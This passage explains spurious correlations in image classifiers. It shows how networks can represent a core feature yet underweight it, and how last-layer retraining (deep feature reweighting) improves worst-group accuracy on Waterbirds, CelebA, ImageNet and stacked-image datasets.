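# Core features that are present but underweighted in classifiers that rely on spurious cues

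## How a classifier can follow the wrong cue and still represent the right feature

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "butterfly" or "tench". Programmers build one by training a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights, on labelled pictures. The network can learn to use anything in those pictures that helps predict the label. In ImageNet, a large public photo collection, most pictures of butterflies also show flowers, and most pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding the fish. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give both as examples of a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the label is correct.

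Suppose a network fails to recognize a tench when there is no angler in the image. It may have computed little about the fish, or it may have represented the fish but given the angler more weight in the sum that produced its answer. We can't tell which from the mistakes alone.

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that networks often learn the right feature quite well even while they rely on a misleading one. Before that, researchers often blamed this reliance on a failure to learn the right feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) had shown that, on datasets they built, networks relied entirely on the simplest feature that predicted the label and ignored more complex ones that predicted it equally well. The two findings can both be true, but of different data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino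 and colleagues (2026) propose a theory in which a network moves from simple shortcuts to complex features as its training data grows, but only once the better fit justifies the extra complexity.

If the feature is missing, the whole network has to be retrained, probably on better data, but an underweighted feature only requires a new final layer, which can take minutes to fit. The difference also matters when training a probe (a small classifier that detects a concept from a network's internal numbers), because a probe can find an underweighted concept even if the network's decisions don't depend on it.

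### Representation, last layer and groups

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, write a classifier as two functions, one applied after the other. A feature extractor turns the input into a vector of numbers, the representation. A classification head, typically a single linear layer, turns that vector into a class. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the representation has 2,048 entries. With two classes the last layer computes

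$$\text{score}(x) = w_1 r_1(x) + w_2 r_2(x) + \dots + w_d r_d(x) + b$$

where the $r_i(x)$ are the entries of the representation, the $w_i$ are the last layer's weights and $b$ is a constant. A positive score gives one label and a negative score the other. All the difficult work of turning pixels into something useful happens in the extractor. The last layer only sets how much each entry counts, and in which direction.

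Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only color gets almost every picture right but fails on polar bears. Shape is harder to compute but would correctly classify nearly all the pictures. Shape is the core feature, the property that makes the label correct. Color is the spurious cue, which goes with the label in the training pictures but doesn't make it correct. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the cue. If we add a few black swans, the example has four groups. White swans and dark bears are the majority groups. Black swans and white bears are the minority groups, which are rare in training because they break the usual pairing of label and color.

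Average accuracy can hide poor performance on minority groups. If polar bears make up 2% of the test pictures, a classifier can mislabel every one of them and still score 98%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training data without regard to groups.

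### Why the "wrong" weights are optimal

A simple example has 1,000 training pictures, half of swans and half of bears, and a representation with two entries, one for shape and one for color. Each entry is +1 when it points to "swan" and −1 when it points to "bear". The shape entry is wrong for 10% of the pictures because some animals stand at odd angles or behind reeds. The color entry is wrong for 5%, which are 25 black swans and 25 white bears. The two entries are independent given the label, so a black swan is no harder to recognize by its shape than a white one.

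How much should each entry count? Decision theorists have studied the same problem as one of weighting experts' votes. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set it out, when the experts err independently and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for an expert who is right with probability $p$ is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The reasoning is Bayes' rule. A swan-shaped reading is nine times as likely to come from a swan as from a bear (0.90 against 0.10), and a white animal is 19 times as likely to be a swan (0.95 against 0.05). Independent evidence multiplies, which puts the odds for a white, swan-shaped animal at 171 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and addition is what a linear layer does:

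$$w_{\text{shape}} = \ln 9 \approx 2.20, \qquad w_{\text{color}} = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$$

Given enough pictures, ordinary training of the last layer arrives at these weights. For a black swan whose shape the classifier reads correctly, the score is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, and the answer is "bear". Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the answer always follows the color, even when the shape reading conflicts with it.

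| Shape reading | Color | Pictures per 1,000 | Answer with weights 2.20 and 2.94 | Answer with weights 2.20 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | usual for the label | 855 | right | right |
| wrong | usual for the label | 95 | right | wrong |
| right | unusual for the label | 45 | wrong | right |
| wrong | unusual for the label | 5 | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | | | 950 | 900 |

Overall accuracy is 95%. It is 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups, even though the representation correctly encodes the shape of 45 of the 50 animals in the minority groups.

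Shape and color conflict in 140 of the training pictures, and color is right in 95 of them and shape in 45. A classifier that followed shape in those pictures would get more of the training data wrong, so relying on color is not a failure of training. Neither a better optimizer nor another million pictures collected the same way would help. The weights are wrong only for someone who will meet black swans and polar bears more often than they appear in the training set, or who cares about them out of proportion to their numbers.

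### What balanced data changes

Suppose that person now collects a small balanced set, with equal numbers from all four groups. Color matches the label in half of these pictures, so its weight, the log-odds of one half, is zero. Shape is still right 90% of the time and keeps its weight of 2.20. If they freeze the extractor and fit a new last layer to the balanced set, the classifier is 90% accurate in every group. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90% without any change to the features. This is last-layer retraining on balanced data, which Kirichenko and colleagues named deep feature reweighting (DFR).

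The repair lowers accuracy on pictures like the original 1,000 from 95% to 90%, because the classifier now gets wrong the 95 pictures in which color had corrected a bad shape reading and gets right only 45 that it used to miss. The same tradeoff occurs in real datasets, though its size varies. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is blond or not blond and the cue is gender, with blond men making up about 1% of the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 46.9% to 88.3%, while mean accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. On MultiNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence contradicts another and the cue is a negation word such as "never", worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% and mean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

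The example also implies that retraining alone has no effect. If the new last layer is fit to another 1,000 pictures with the same 95% match, the color weight is again 2.94. Earlier experiments had seemed to contradict this, with gains reported even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training set. To find out why, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in the training set and in the held-out set, keeping the amount of data constant. They found significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The earlier gains came mostly from procedures that balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by equalizing the classes or by giving extra weight to examples the network got wrong. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy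 dropped as the groups approached equal size, so exact balance is not always best.

The retraining pictures in the example don't have to be exactly balanced. Once color matches the label in fewer than 90% of them, its weight drops below 2.20 and shape decides the label whenever the two disagree. The switch is this abrupt only because the example has just two yes-or-no entries. With 2,048 graded entries, accuracy can change gradually.

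Real representations are also messier in other ways. Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the one truly restrictive assumption in the voting problem, and a network's entries may not separate shape from color so neatly. Still, a weighted sum describes a network better than one might expect. Kirichenko and colleagues gave a trained network photographs of birds, the same birds on a plain background, and the backgrounds without the birds. The score for the bird plus the score for the background was close to the score for the whole photograph.

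### Decodable, weighted, used

People can mean different things when they say that a network "knows" a feature. They may mean that the feature is decodable, so a simple classifier fitted to the representation can predict it. They may mean that the last layer gives it weight. Or they may mean that the decision depends on it, so changing only that feature would change the answer.

The swan classifier shows that a feature can be decodable and have non-negligible weight without changing any decision. Before the repair, shape is decodable with 90% accuracy and has a weight of 2.20, but reversing the shape reading on any of the 1,000 pictures doesn't change the label. It only changes the confidence, which is 99% when shape and color agree and 68% when they conflict. After the repair, color is still perfectly decodable, but it has a weight of zero and affects neither the label nor the confidence.

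Decodability, weighting and dependence therefore need separate evidence. To test decodability, researchers fit a classifier to the representation and score it on new data. They can read the weights from the last layer, though raw weights mislead when entries in the representation overlap or have different scales. Testing dependence requires an intervention. Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values across test examples, which broke its link with the label, and checked whether the network's scores changed. When they shuffled the complex features, the scores barely changed. This shows that the output did not depend on those features, but not whether the representation contained them. Kirichenko and colleagues later used a decoding test on similar data, and they say their results do not contradict the earlier ones.

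The difference between representing a feature and weighting it also shows up when researchers train whole networks to resist spurious cues. Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods such as group DRO, which uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst group. The special methods began with much better worst-group accuracy on most of the six datasets. When the researchers fitted a new last layer on balanced data to every network, that advantage shrank to 1–2% at most, so the special training had mostly improved how the last layer weighted the features.

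### A probe is a last layer put to another use

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a separate classifier $g$ trained to predict a property $z$ from $f_l(x)$, the representation at layer $l$ of an already trained network $f$. If $g$ is linear, $l$ is the layer just before the output, and $z$ is the class label, training the probe is the same as last-layer retraining, and both are fit with logistic regression. Izmailov and colleagues retrain the last layer to measure how well the core feature can be decoded, then fit another classifier to measure how well the spurious cue can be decoded.

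In a repair, the fitted weights replace the old last layer and determine every decision from then on. A probing study leaves the old layer in place and treats the probe's accuracy as a finding about the network. That accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded, and Belinkov names the disconnect between probe and network as a main limitation of the method. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this directly on language tasks and found that probes for grammatical properties such as tense scored about the same whether or not the network's task required the property. A representation can also hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Belinkov notes that probes extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, so a high score is evidence about training only when compared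 with a baseline.

A language model's output can differ widely from what its internal activations encode. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists probing studies that recovered sentence structure and factual knowledge from these activations, and even the correct answer when the model's output was false. That last result resembles the black swan example, where the model also represents the right information internally but gives the wrong answer.

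The meaning of a probe's result depends on the layer being probed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that later layers may be unable to use what a probe decodes from an earlier one, and that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. The first problem mostly disappears just before the output, where a linear probe and the last layer are the same kind of function of the same vector. The last layer could extract anything the probe can if it had different weights. If a probe can decode the core feature there, it is plausible that retraining only the last layer would repair the classifier. The same probe score halfway through a language model is weaker evidence that such a simple repair would work.

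A probe is the same object as the last layer, so it has the same weakness. A "swan" probe trained on the original 1,000 pictures has weights of 2.20 for shape and 2.94 for color, so it will report color even though it is labeled "swan". *Representation in large language models* credits Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) with the general point that one can seldom tell whether a probe has found the intended feature or something that happened to accompany it in the training set. Accuracy on more data of the same kind won't reveal the error, because the swan probe scores 95% there, while a probe that reads shape alone scores 90%.

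## Bird photographs: retraining only the last layer

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a close real-data counterpart to the swan example. It is a set of bird pictures in which the background matches the label 95% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues used it in 2022 as their main evidence that a classifier can follow the background and still represent the bird. Their experiments are strong evidence that a new last layer can repair such a classifier, but much weaker evidence that the network learned about birds from the misleading pictures, because it started from weights trained on ImageNet.

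### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs from a standard collection, using outlines that came with the photographs, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, have the label "waterbird". All other birds are "landbirds". The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests. The training set has 4,795 pictures:

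| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset and state that the group with 56 pictures is waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues mistakenly list the same four numbers in reverse order, which would make waterbirds on water the largest group. Both orders give a 95-to-5 split for each kind of bird, so the mistake doesn't show in the proportions.

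A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures (95%) correctly and misclassify every picture in the minority groups.

For the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, so there would be enough unusual pictures to measure accuracy on them. When researchers report mean accuracy on Waterbirds, they weight each group by its share of the training set to estimate how the classifier would do on pictures like those it was trained on. Sagawa and colleagues point out that in a typical project, the validation set would come from the same skewed data as the training set.

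### Taking the background away

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
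| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on the usual 95% version gets more than a quarter of its worst group wrong, but on pictures with grey backgrounds its accuracy is within two points of that of a network trained on such pictures. Even the network trained without any minority pictures reaches 94% once the background is removed. The swan classifier would behave the same way. If we blanked out the color, shape, with its weight of 2.20, would decide the answer, and accuracy would be 90% in every group.

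A classifier that followed only the background would score 0% in the minority groups, as the swan classifier did by following only color. This network scores 73.8% in its worst group, so it already gives the bird enough weight to override the background in most of those images.

The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey pictures, so it could not have learned that forests go with landbirds, yet its accuracy falls by 20 points when backgrounds appear. Unfamiliar scenery alone apparently lowers a bird classifier's accuracy, so a gap between the two columns doesn't by itself prove that a network has learned the spurious correlation. The first three rows are better evidence, because accuracy on ordinary pictures drops from 91.9% to 38.4% as the background matches the label more closely, while accuracy on grey pictures hardly changes.

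A blank background might also push the score toward one label. Kirichenko and colleagues raise this problem for a set of stacked images, where an empty half may look more like one digit than another. Their repair, retraining only the last layer, is a more direct test because it measures whether the core feature can be decoded from the representation.

### Reversing the task

To test whether networks simply find backgrounds easier than birds, Kirichenko and colleagues swapped the roles. They trained the network to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious cue, and found nearly the same pattern in reverse. When bird and background matched in 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary pictures and 93.1% on pictures with the birds removed. With a 100% match, the figures were 36.1% and 92.7%. A network can evidently rely on the bird when the bird correlates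 with the label, so the original failure can be explained without a special bias toward backgrounds.

However, backgrounds seem to interfere with recognizing birds more than birds interfere with recognizing backgrounds, even when the added part was never a useful cue during training. Adding birds barely affected a network trained on empty backgrounds, which scored 91.8%, while the network trained on grey birds scored only 75.2% when backgrounds were added.

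### Scores that add up

In the swan example, the contributions of shape and color add up because the representation has a separate entry for each. A ResNet-50 is not guaranteed to have such separate entries, because its dozens of layers mix bird and background pixels before the last layer. The network might, for instance, extract less information about the bird when there is a forest behind it. If so, reweighting the final entries could not recover the missing information.

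This is why the finding about scores mentioned earlier, which Kirichenko and colleagues call logit additivity, is useful. (A logit is the score for a class before the network converts it to a probability.) For the one network they tested,

$$\text{score}(\text{photograph}) \approx \text{score}(\text{bird alone}) + \text{score}(\text{background alone})$$

The scores for complete photographs correlated more strongly with the scores for birds alone than with those for backgrounds alone, which fits the observation that the bird usually determines the classification when the two conflict. Bird and background scores were uncorrelated on the test set, as expected when every kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

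If the contributions add, a waterbird on land gets the wrong label only when the background's contribution is larger than the bird's. A repair then needs to shrink the background's contribution relative to the bird's. This may not be possible, because the same entry may respond to both bird and background, and lowering its weight would reduce both contributions. The evidence for additivity is also limited to scatter plots for one network on pictures made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The two contributions may not separate as cleanly in a natural photograph, where the bird may be half hidden by reeds or reflected in the water.

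### Deep feature reweighting step by step

In the version that Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, DFR works as follows.

1. Train the whole network on the training set in the ordinary way, without group labels. For Waterbirds they started from ImageNet weights and trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Run the validation pictures through the frozen network and save the representation of each one.
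3. Standardize the vectors. For each of the 2,048 entries, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on the data used for retraining.
4. Make a balanced set. Keep every picture from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the balanced set, with an L1 penalty on the weights.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are ten sets of weights, each from a different random draw, and average them. The average is the new last layer.

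With labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and standardized vectors $z_i$, step 5 finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{2048} |w_j|$$

The sum on the left is the usual loss, which is large when the classifier assigns high probability to the wrong class. The L1 penalty on the right grows with the absolute size of the weights, and it tends to set the weights of unhelpful entries to exactly zero. Without standardizing, an entry that varied over a tiny range would need a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty would remove it even if it were useful.

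The penalty is needed because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds it has about 500 pictures, and 2,048 adjustable weights can fit 500 labels in many ways, most of which rely on chance details of those pictures. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, is the only setting to choose. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the classifier on half of the validation set, picked the strength with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted the classifier on the whole validation set.

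Averaging classifiers fitted to different balanced sets uses pictures that any single set leaves out. On CelebA, the smallest group, blond men, makes up less than 1% of a validation set of about 20,000 pictures, so each balanced set has fewer than 200 pictures per group and leaves out nearly all the rest. A single fit gave a worst-group accuracy of about 85%, and the average of three gave 88.6%. Averaging adds no computation when the classifier is in use, because the average of several linear classifiers is a single linear classifier.

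### Results on birds and hair color

On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, but mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The retrained classifier therefore made about three times as many mistakes on pictures distributed like the training set (5.8% instead of 1.9%). On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose more, by about 41 points, and mean accuracy fell by a similar amount, four points in the main results. An appendix table lists the retrained CelebA classifier's mean accuracy as 89.6%, not the 91.3% in the main results, which would make the drop nearly six points.

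The table compares these results with those of group DRO, which trains the entire network to do well on the group where it performs worst, and those of two DFR variants that take their balanced set from the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
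| DFR on validation pictures | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| DFR on reused training pictures | 90.2% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 90.6% |
| DFR on training pictures, with minority groups held out of ordinary training | 89.9% | 94.3% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

DFR and group DRO perform about equally well. DFR is 1.5 points ahead on Waterbirds, slightly more than the 1.1-point uncertainty that Sagawa and colleagues report for group DRO. It is 0.6 points behind on CelebA, well within their reported uncertainty of 2.3 points, which corresponds to a test group of fewer than 200 blond men.

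The two methods use different information, however. Group DRO needs a group label on every training picture, all 162,770 in CelebA, and uses the validation set only to choose settings. DFR needs group labels only on the validation set, but it trains on that set. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labelled data should use it to improve the classifier, not just to tune it. That seems right, but it means DFR learns from pictures that group DRO never trains on. Spread Spurious Attribute, a method that uses the same labels as DFR, scored slightly lower on Waterbirds (89.0%) and slightly higher on CelebA (89.8%).

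DFR's clearer advantage is that it is easy to run. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with standard settings reached only 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where it did no better than ordinary training. The network had learned to classify every training picture correctly, including the rare ones, so there was no loss left to reduce in the worst group. To get the best results from group DRO, they had to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with penalties on the weights up to 10,000 times the usual size or by ending training early. They also had to adjust for group sizes. Testing each of these settings means training a full network, whereas DFR can reuse the saved vectors and try another penalty with very little computation.

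### Which parts of the procedure matter

Perfect accuracy on the training set also affects DFR. The swan classifier got 5% of its training pictures wrong, but real networks are large enough to memorize the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained ordinary networks that got at least 99.9% of the training pictures right in every group, but only 60.0% in the worst group of new Waterbirds pictures.

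This helps explain why reusing training pictures works less well, particularly on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 80.7% instead of 88.3%. The network was trained on the blond men in its training set, so it represents them differently from other blond men. A last layer fitted to those representations then has to classify pictures whose representations are different. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the representations for Waterbirds and saw this shift in the minority groups. When they held the minority groups out of ordinary training and used them only to fit the new last layer, the shift disappeared, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 89.0%. A picture from a rare group can therefore be more useful for fitting the last layer if the rest of the network has never trained on it. They advise collecting a separate balanced set.

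The L1 penalty is worth about five points on Waterbirds and two on CelebA. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% and 86.0%.

Retraining more of the network doesn't help. Kirichenko and colleagues reset different parts of it and trained them again on the balanced validation pictures:

| Part retrained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
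| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| Whole network | 35.6% | 77.8% |

A few hundred pictures are enough to choose weights for existing features but far too few to relearn them. The result would probably differ if the balanced set were large or the features were poor.

Adjusting less than the full last layer fails too. Kirichenko and colleagues tried a method from Kang and colleagues (2019), designed for datasets with rare classes, that keeps the old last layer and only rescales each class's score by a single multiplier. It reached 40.0% on Waterbirds and 35.6% on CelebA, both below ordinary training. Rescaling can make the classifier predict "waterbird" more often, but it can't raise the weight of the bird's entries relative to the background's within that class.

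The settings of the original training run have surprisingly little effect on accuracy after DFR. Across eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The network that started at 24.1% ended only 1.5 points below the one that started at 76.5%. A classifier's failures on minority groups are therefore a poor guide to what its representation contains. Accuracy after DFR is more informative than the size of the gain, which depends a good deal on how bad the starting classifier was.

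### Where the bird features came from

DFR assumes that the feature extractor still learns the right features from the contaminated data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states explicitly. But a network that starts from ImageNet weights has already been trained on a very large photo collection whose categories include dozens of kinds of bird, so it is unclear whether it learned its bird features from Waterbirds or already had them.

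To answer this, Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to an ImageNet network with no further training, and to networks trained on each dataset from random weights. The three rows below give worst-group accuracy after DFR.

| Source of the features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

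On Waterbirds, most of the worst-group accuracy after DFR comes from ImageNet pretraining. ImageNet features give 88.7% before any training on the biased pictures, and that training adds just over four points. A network trained only on Waterbirds had a mean accuracy of 88.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%. DFR raised its worst-group accuracy to only 53.9%, when guessing at random would give 50%. Its mean accuracy fell to 62.6%, because the new last layer ignored the background and the features held little other useful information. This network's representation contained little of the core feature, which is the problem researchers used to suspect, and reweighting could not fix it.

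On Waterbirds, DFR brought the network trained without minority groups to 89.9%, even though the background had predicted the label perfectly throughout its training. This is only about one point more than ImageNet features give with no bird training. The comparison is rough because the balanced sets came from different pictures, but it suggests that the network kept the bird features it began with and gained little from pictures in which the background always predicted the label. Fine-tuning an ImageNet network (continuing to train all its layers) on the balanced validation pictures alone, without ever using biased pictures, gave 89.3%.

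The Waterbirds results show that ordinary training on biased data did not destroy features the network already had from pretraining. This is still useful to know, because anyone who adapts a pretrained network to a small dataset is in the same situation, and every method in the comparison above began with pretrained weights. But it doesn't show that networks learn the core feature from misleading data, and it gives no reason to expect that feature to be present when pretraining covered nothing like it.

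Kirichenko and colleagues attribute how little the network trained from scratch learned about birds to the size of the dataset, since 4,795 pictures are too few to train a good feature extractor. The background may also have removed the need to learn about birds. Separating these explanations would require training a network from scratch on equally many pictures with balanced backgrounds. If it also ended up near 54%, the background cue would not be the cause.

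CelebA supports the stronger claim. ImageNet features give only 73.1% on CelebA, while training from scratch on the biased faces gives 85.0%, within about three points of the best result. The network must have learned most of the features it needed for classifying hair color from CelebA itself, even though gender was available as a cue throughout training. CelebA also has 34 times as many training pictures as Waterbirds, so the result fits the theory of Marty and colleagues that a network learns more complex features as its training data grow.

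Another reason to expect success on CelebA is that gender alone isn't enough to predict hair color well. The training set is about 44% dark-haired women, 14% blond women, 41% dark-haired men and 1% blond men. Since most women and nearly all men are dark-haired, a classifier that uses only gender can do no better than predict "not blond" every time, which is right for 85% of the pictures. The trained network reaches 95.3%, so it must distinguish blond women from dark-haired women. It still has to do this when blond men are held out of training. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background alone gives 95%, which leaves much less to gain from learning about the bird.

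Hair color is also an easy feature, because it appears as a patch of color in much the same part of every portrait. CelebA therefore shows that a network with plenty of data can learn an easy core feature that it needs while also picking up a cue. The CelebA result can't show how well this carries over to a subtle core feature and a cue that is almost always right.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

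Waterbirds is artificial, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to reduce two biases of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, one of which is reliance on backgrounds. They tested this with ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes, and a version of it that places each object on the background of a random picture. They froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and fitted one last layer to 45,000 original pictures. The resulting model scored 92% on objects with black backgrounds but 86% on objects with random backgrounds, so the representation contained information about the objects that this layer did not use well.

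Retraining the last layer on pictures with random backgrounds made the classifier less dependent on the background. Its prediction stayed the same in 92.4% of cases when the background was changed, up from 87.5%. When the object and background came from different classes, it predicted the background's class in 11.2% of pictures, down from 14.8%. This improvement is modest, since the classifier still made that error about three-quarters as often as before. Accuracy on the original pictures fell slightly, as expected when the background is often a legitimate clue.

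The limit is much clearer for texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) tested networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 labeled 21.4% of these pictures by shape, a share called its shape bias. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with the original textures replaced through style transfer.

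| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| New last layer, stylized pictures | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| New last layer, stylized and ordinary pictures | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network, stylized pictures | 81.4% | 60.3% |

Retraining only the last layer raised shape bias to just 34% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by almost 11 points. Training the whole network on the same stylized pictures raised shape bias to 81.4%. Since the data were the same, the difference must come from the features. The standard network represents some shape information but gives it too little weight. It also seems to lack much of the shape information that a network trained without texture cues would compute, at least in a form that a linear layer can use.

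Retraining the last layer on a mixture of ordinary and stylized pictures lowered accuracy less, and it slightly raised accuracy on pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions, from 39.8% to 40.7%. A whole network trained on that mixture reached 45.7%.

### How DFR ranks in later comparisons

These results date from 2022, and most come from one architecture, ResNet-50. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiments with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and found similar but sometimes smaller effects.

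A year later, other researchers trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Change is Hard*). In their hardest test, no method had group labels, even for choosing its settings, so methods that normally balance groups could balance only classes. DFR had the best average worst-group accuracy, 66.2%, but it was only 0.1 percentage points ahead of a similar method that refits the last layer on class-balanced data. Group DRO averaged 64.5% and ordinary training 59.9%.

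The average combines very different results on the two datasets discussed here. On Waterbirds, DFR scored 89.0%, and the next best method 77.5%. On CelebA, it scored 73.7%, marginally behind a method that simply resamples the training data. A likely explanation is that the Waterbirds validation set, unusually, already has half of each kind of bird on each background. Balancing its classes therefore also balances the groups, so a last layer fitted to it can learn to ignore the background without group labels. Balancing the classes in CelebA doesn't balance the groups, because most of the blond people are still women. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% on CelebA using group labels, and the gap between the two scores suggests how much those labels help, although the two studies differ in other ways too.

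Yang and colleagues also found that pretraining on larger and more varied datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy on images, which agrees with the Waterbirds result. They caution against ranking methods by worst-group accuracy alone, because models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. This means that for at least one class, a smaller share of the images given that label belonged to it.

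By 2026, researchers were comparing new methods with DFR and building on it. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) also uses a small balanced set after ordinary training, but changes how the network combines features from different parts of the picture before they reach the last layer. In the paper's own tests on six image benchmarks, it consistently beat the other methods tested, including DFR. If other researchers confirm the result, some of the remaining error comes from the way networks merge bird and background into one vector, which a new last layer cannot undo. *SAGE* (September 2026) addresses the shortage of balanced pictures by generating them, then applies ordinary DFR to the generated set. It reports better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA without a large loss in average accuracy.

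## Stacked images: when a strong or simple cue keeps the core feature from being learned

Stacked images avoid the main complication of the Waterbirds results, that the networks began with features from ImageNet, because researchers can train networks on them from random weights. Each image in the Dominoes datasets stacks two small pictures, a handwritten digit that is very easy to classify and a harder picture that determines the label. Researchers can choose how often the digit agrees with the label and how hard the other picture is. The core feature is decodable as long as the digit occasionally disagrees with the label, but a new last layer can recover very little of it when the digit always agrees and the other picture is hard.

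### Total reliance on the easy half

Shah and colleagues built such a dataset from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Images in one class showed a zero above a car, and images in the other showed a one above a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label. A network trained only on the photographs classified 95.4% of them correctly. But four architectures trained on the stacked images all reached 100% accuracy, and the shuffling test described earlier showed that they used only the digit.

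To test whether the networks ignored the photograph only because they could classify the images without it, Shah and colleagues used synthetic data where the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and each harder feature was always right. Each harder feature was a number whose range was divided into seven regions of alternating class, so separating the classes required six thresholds. Networks learned these features perfectly when the simple one was removed. When it was present, they relied on it alone and scored about 95% on new data. They also fitted between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they apparently memorized most of the exceptions to the simple feature without learning the harder ones.

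A theorem in the same work addresses the representation itself, which shuffling can't test. It covers only a small case, a network with one hidden layer trained on one simple feature and one that needs two cut points. In that network, the hidden layer's weights on the harder feature barely move from their random starting values.

### What a new last layer can recover

Kirichenko and colleagues returned to the stacked images with a decoding test. They kept a zero or a one in the top half and used three kinds of picture in the bottom half:

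- a seven or a nine, also from MNIST
- a coat or a dress, from a collection of clothing pictures called Fashion-MNIST
- a car or a truck, from CIFAR-10

The bottom half of each image always determined the label. The digit on top matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The researchers trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, from random weights on each version, then fitted a logistic regression on its representation using a balanced set.

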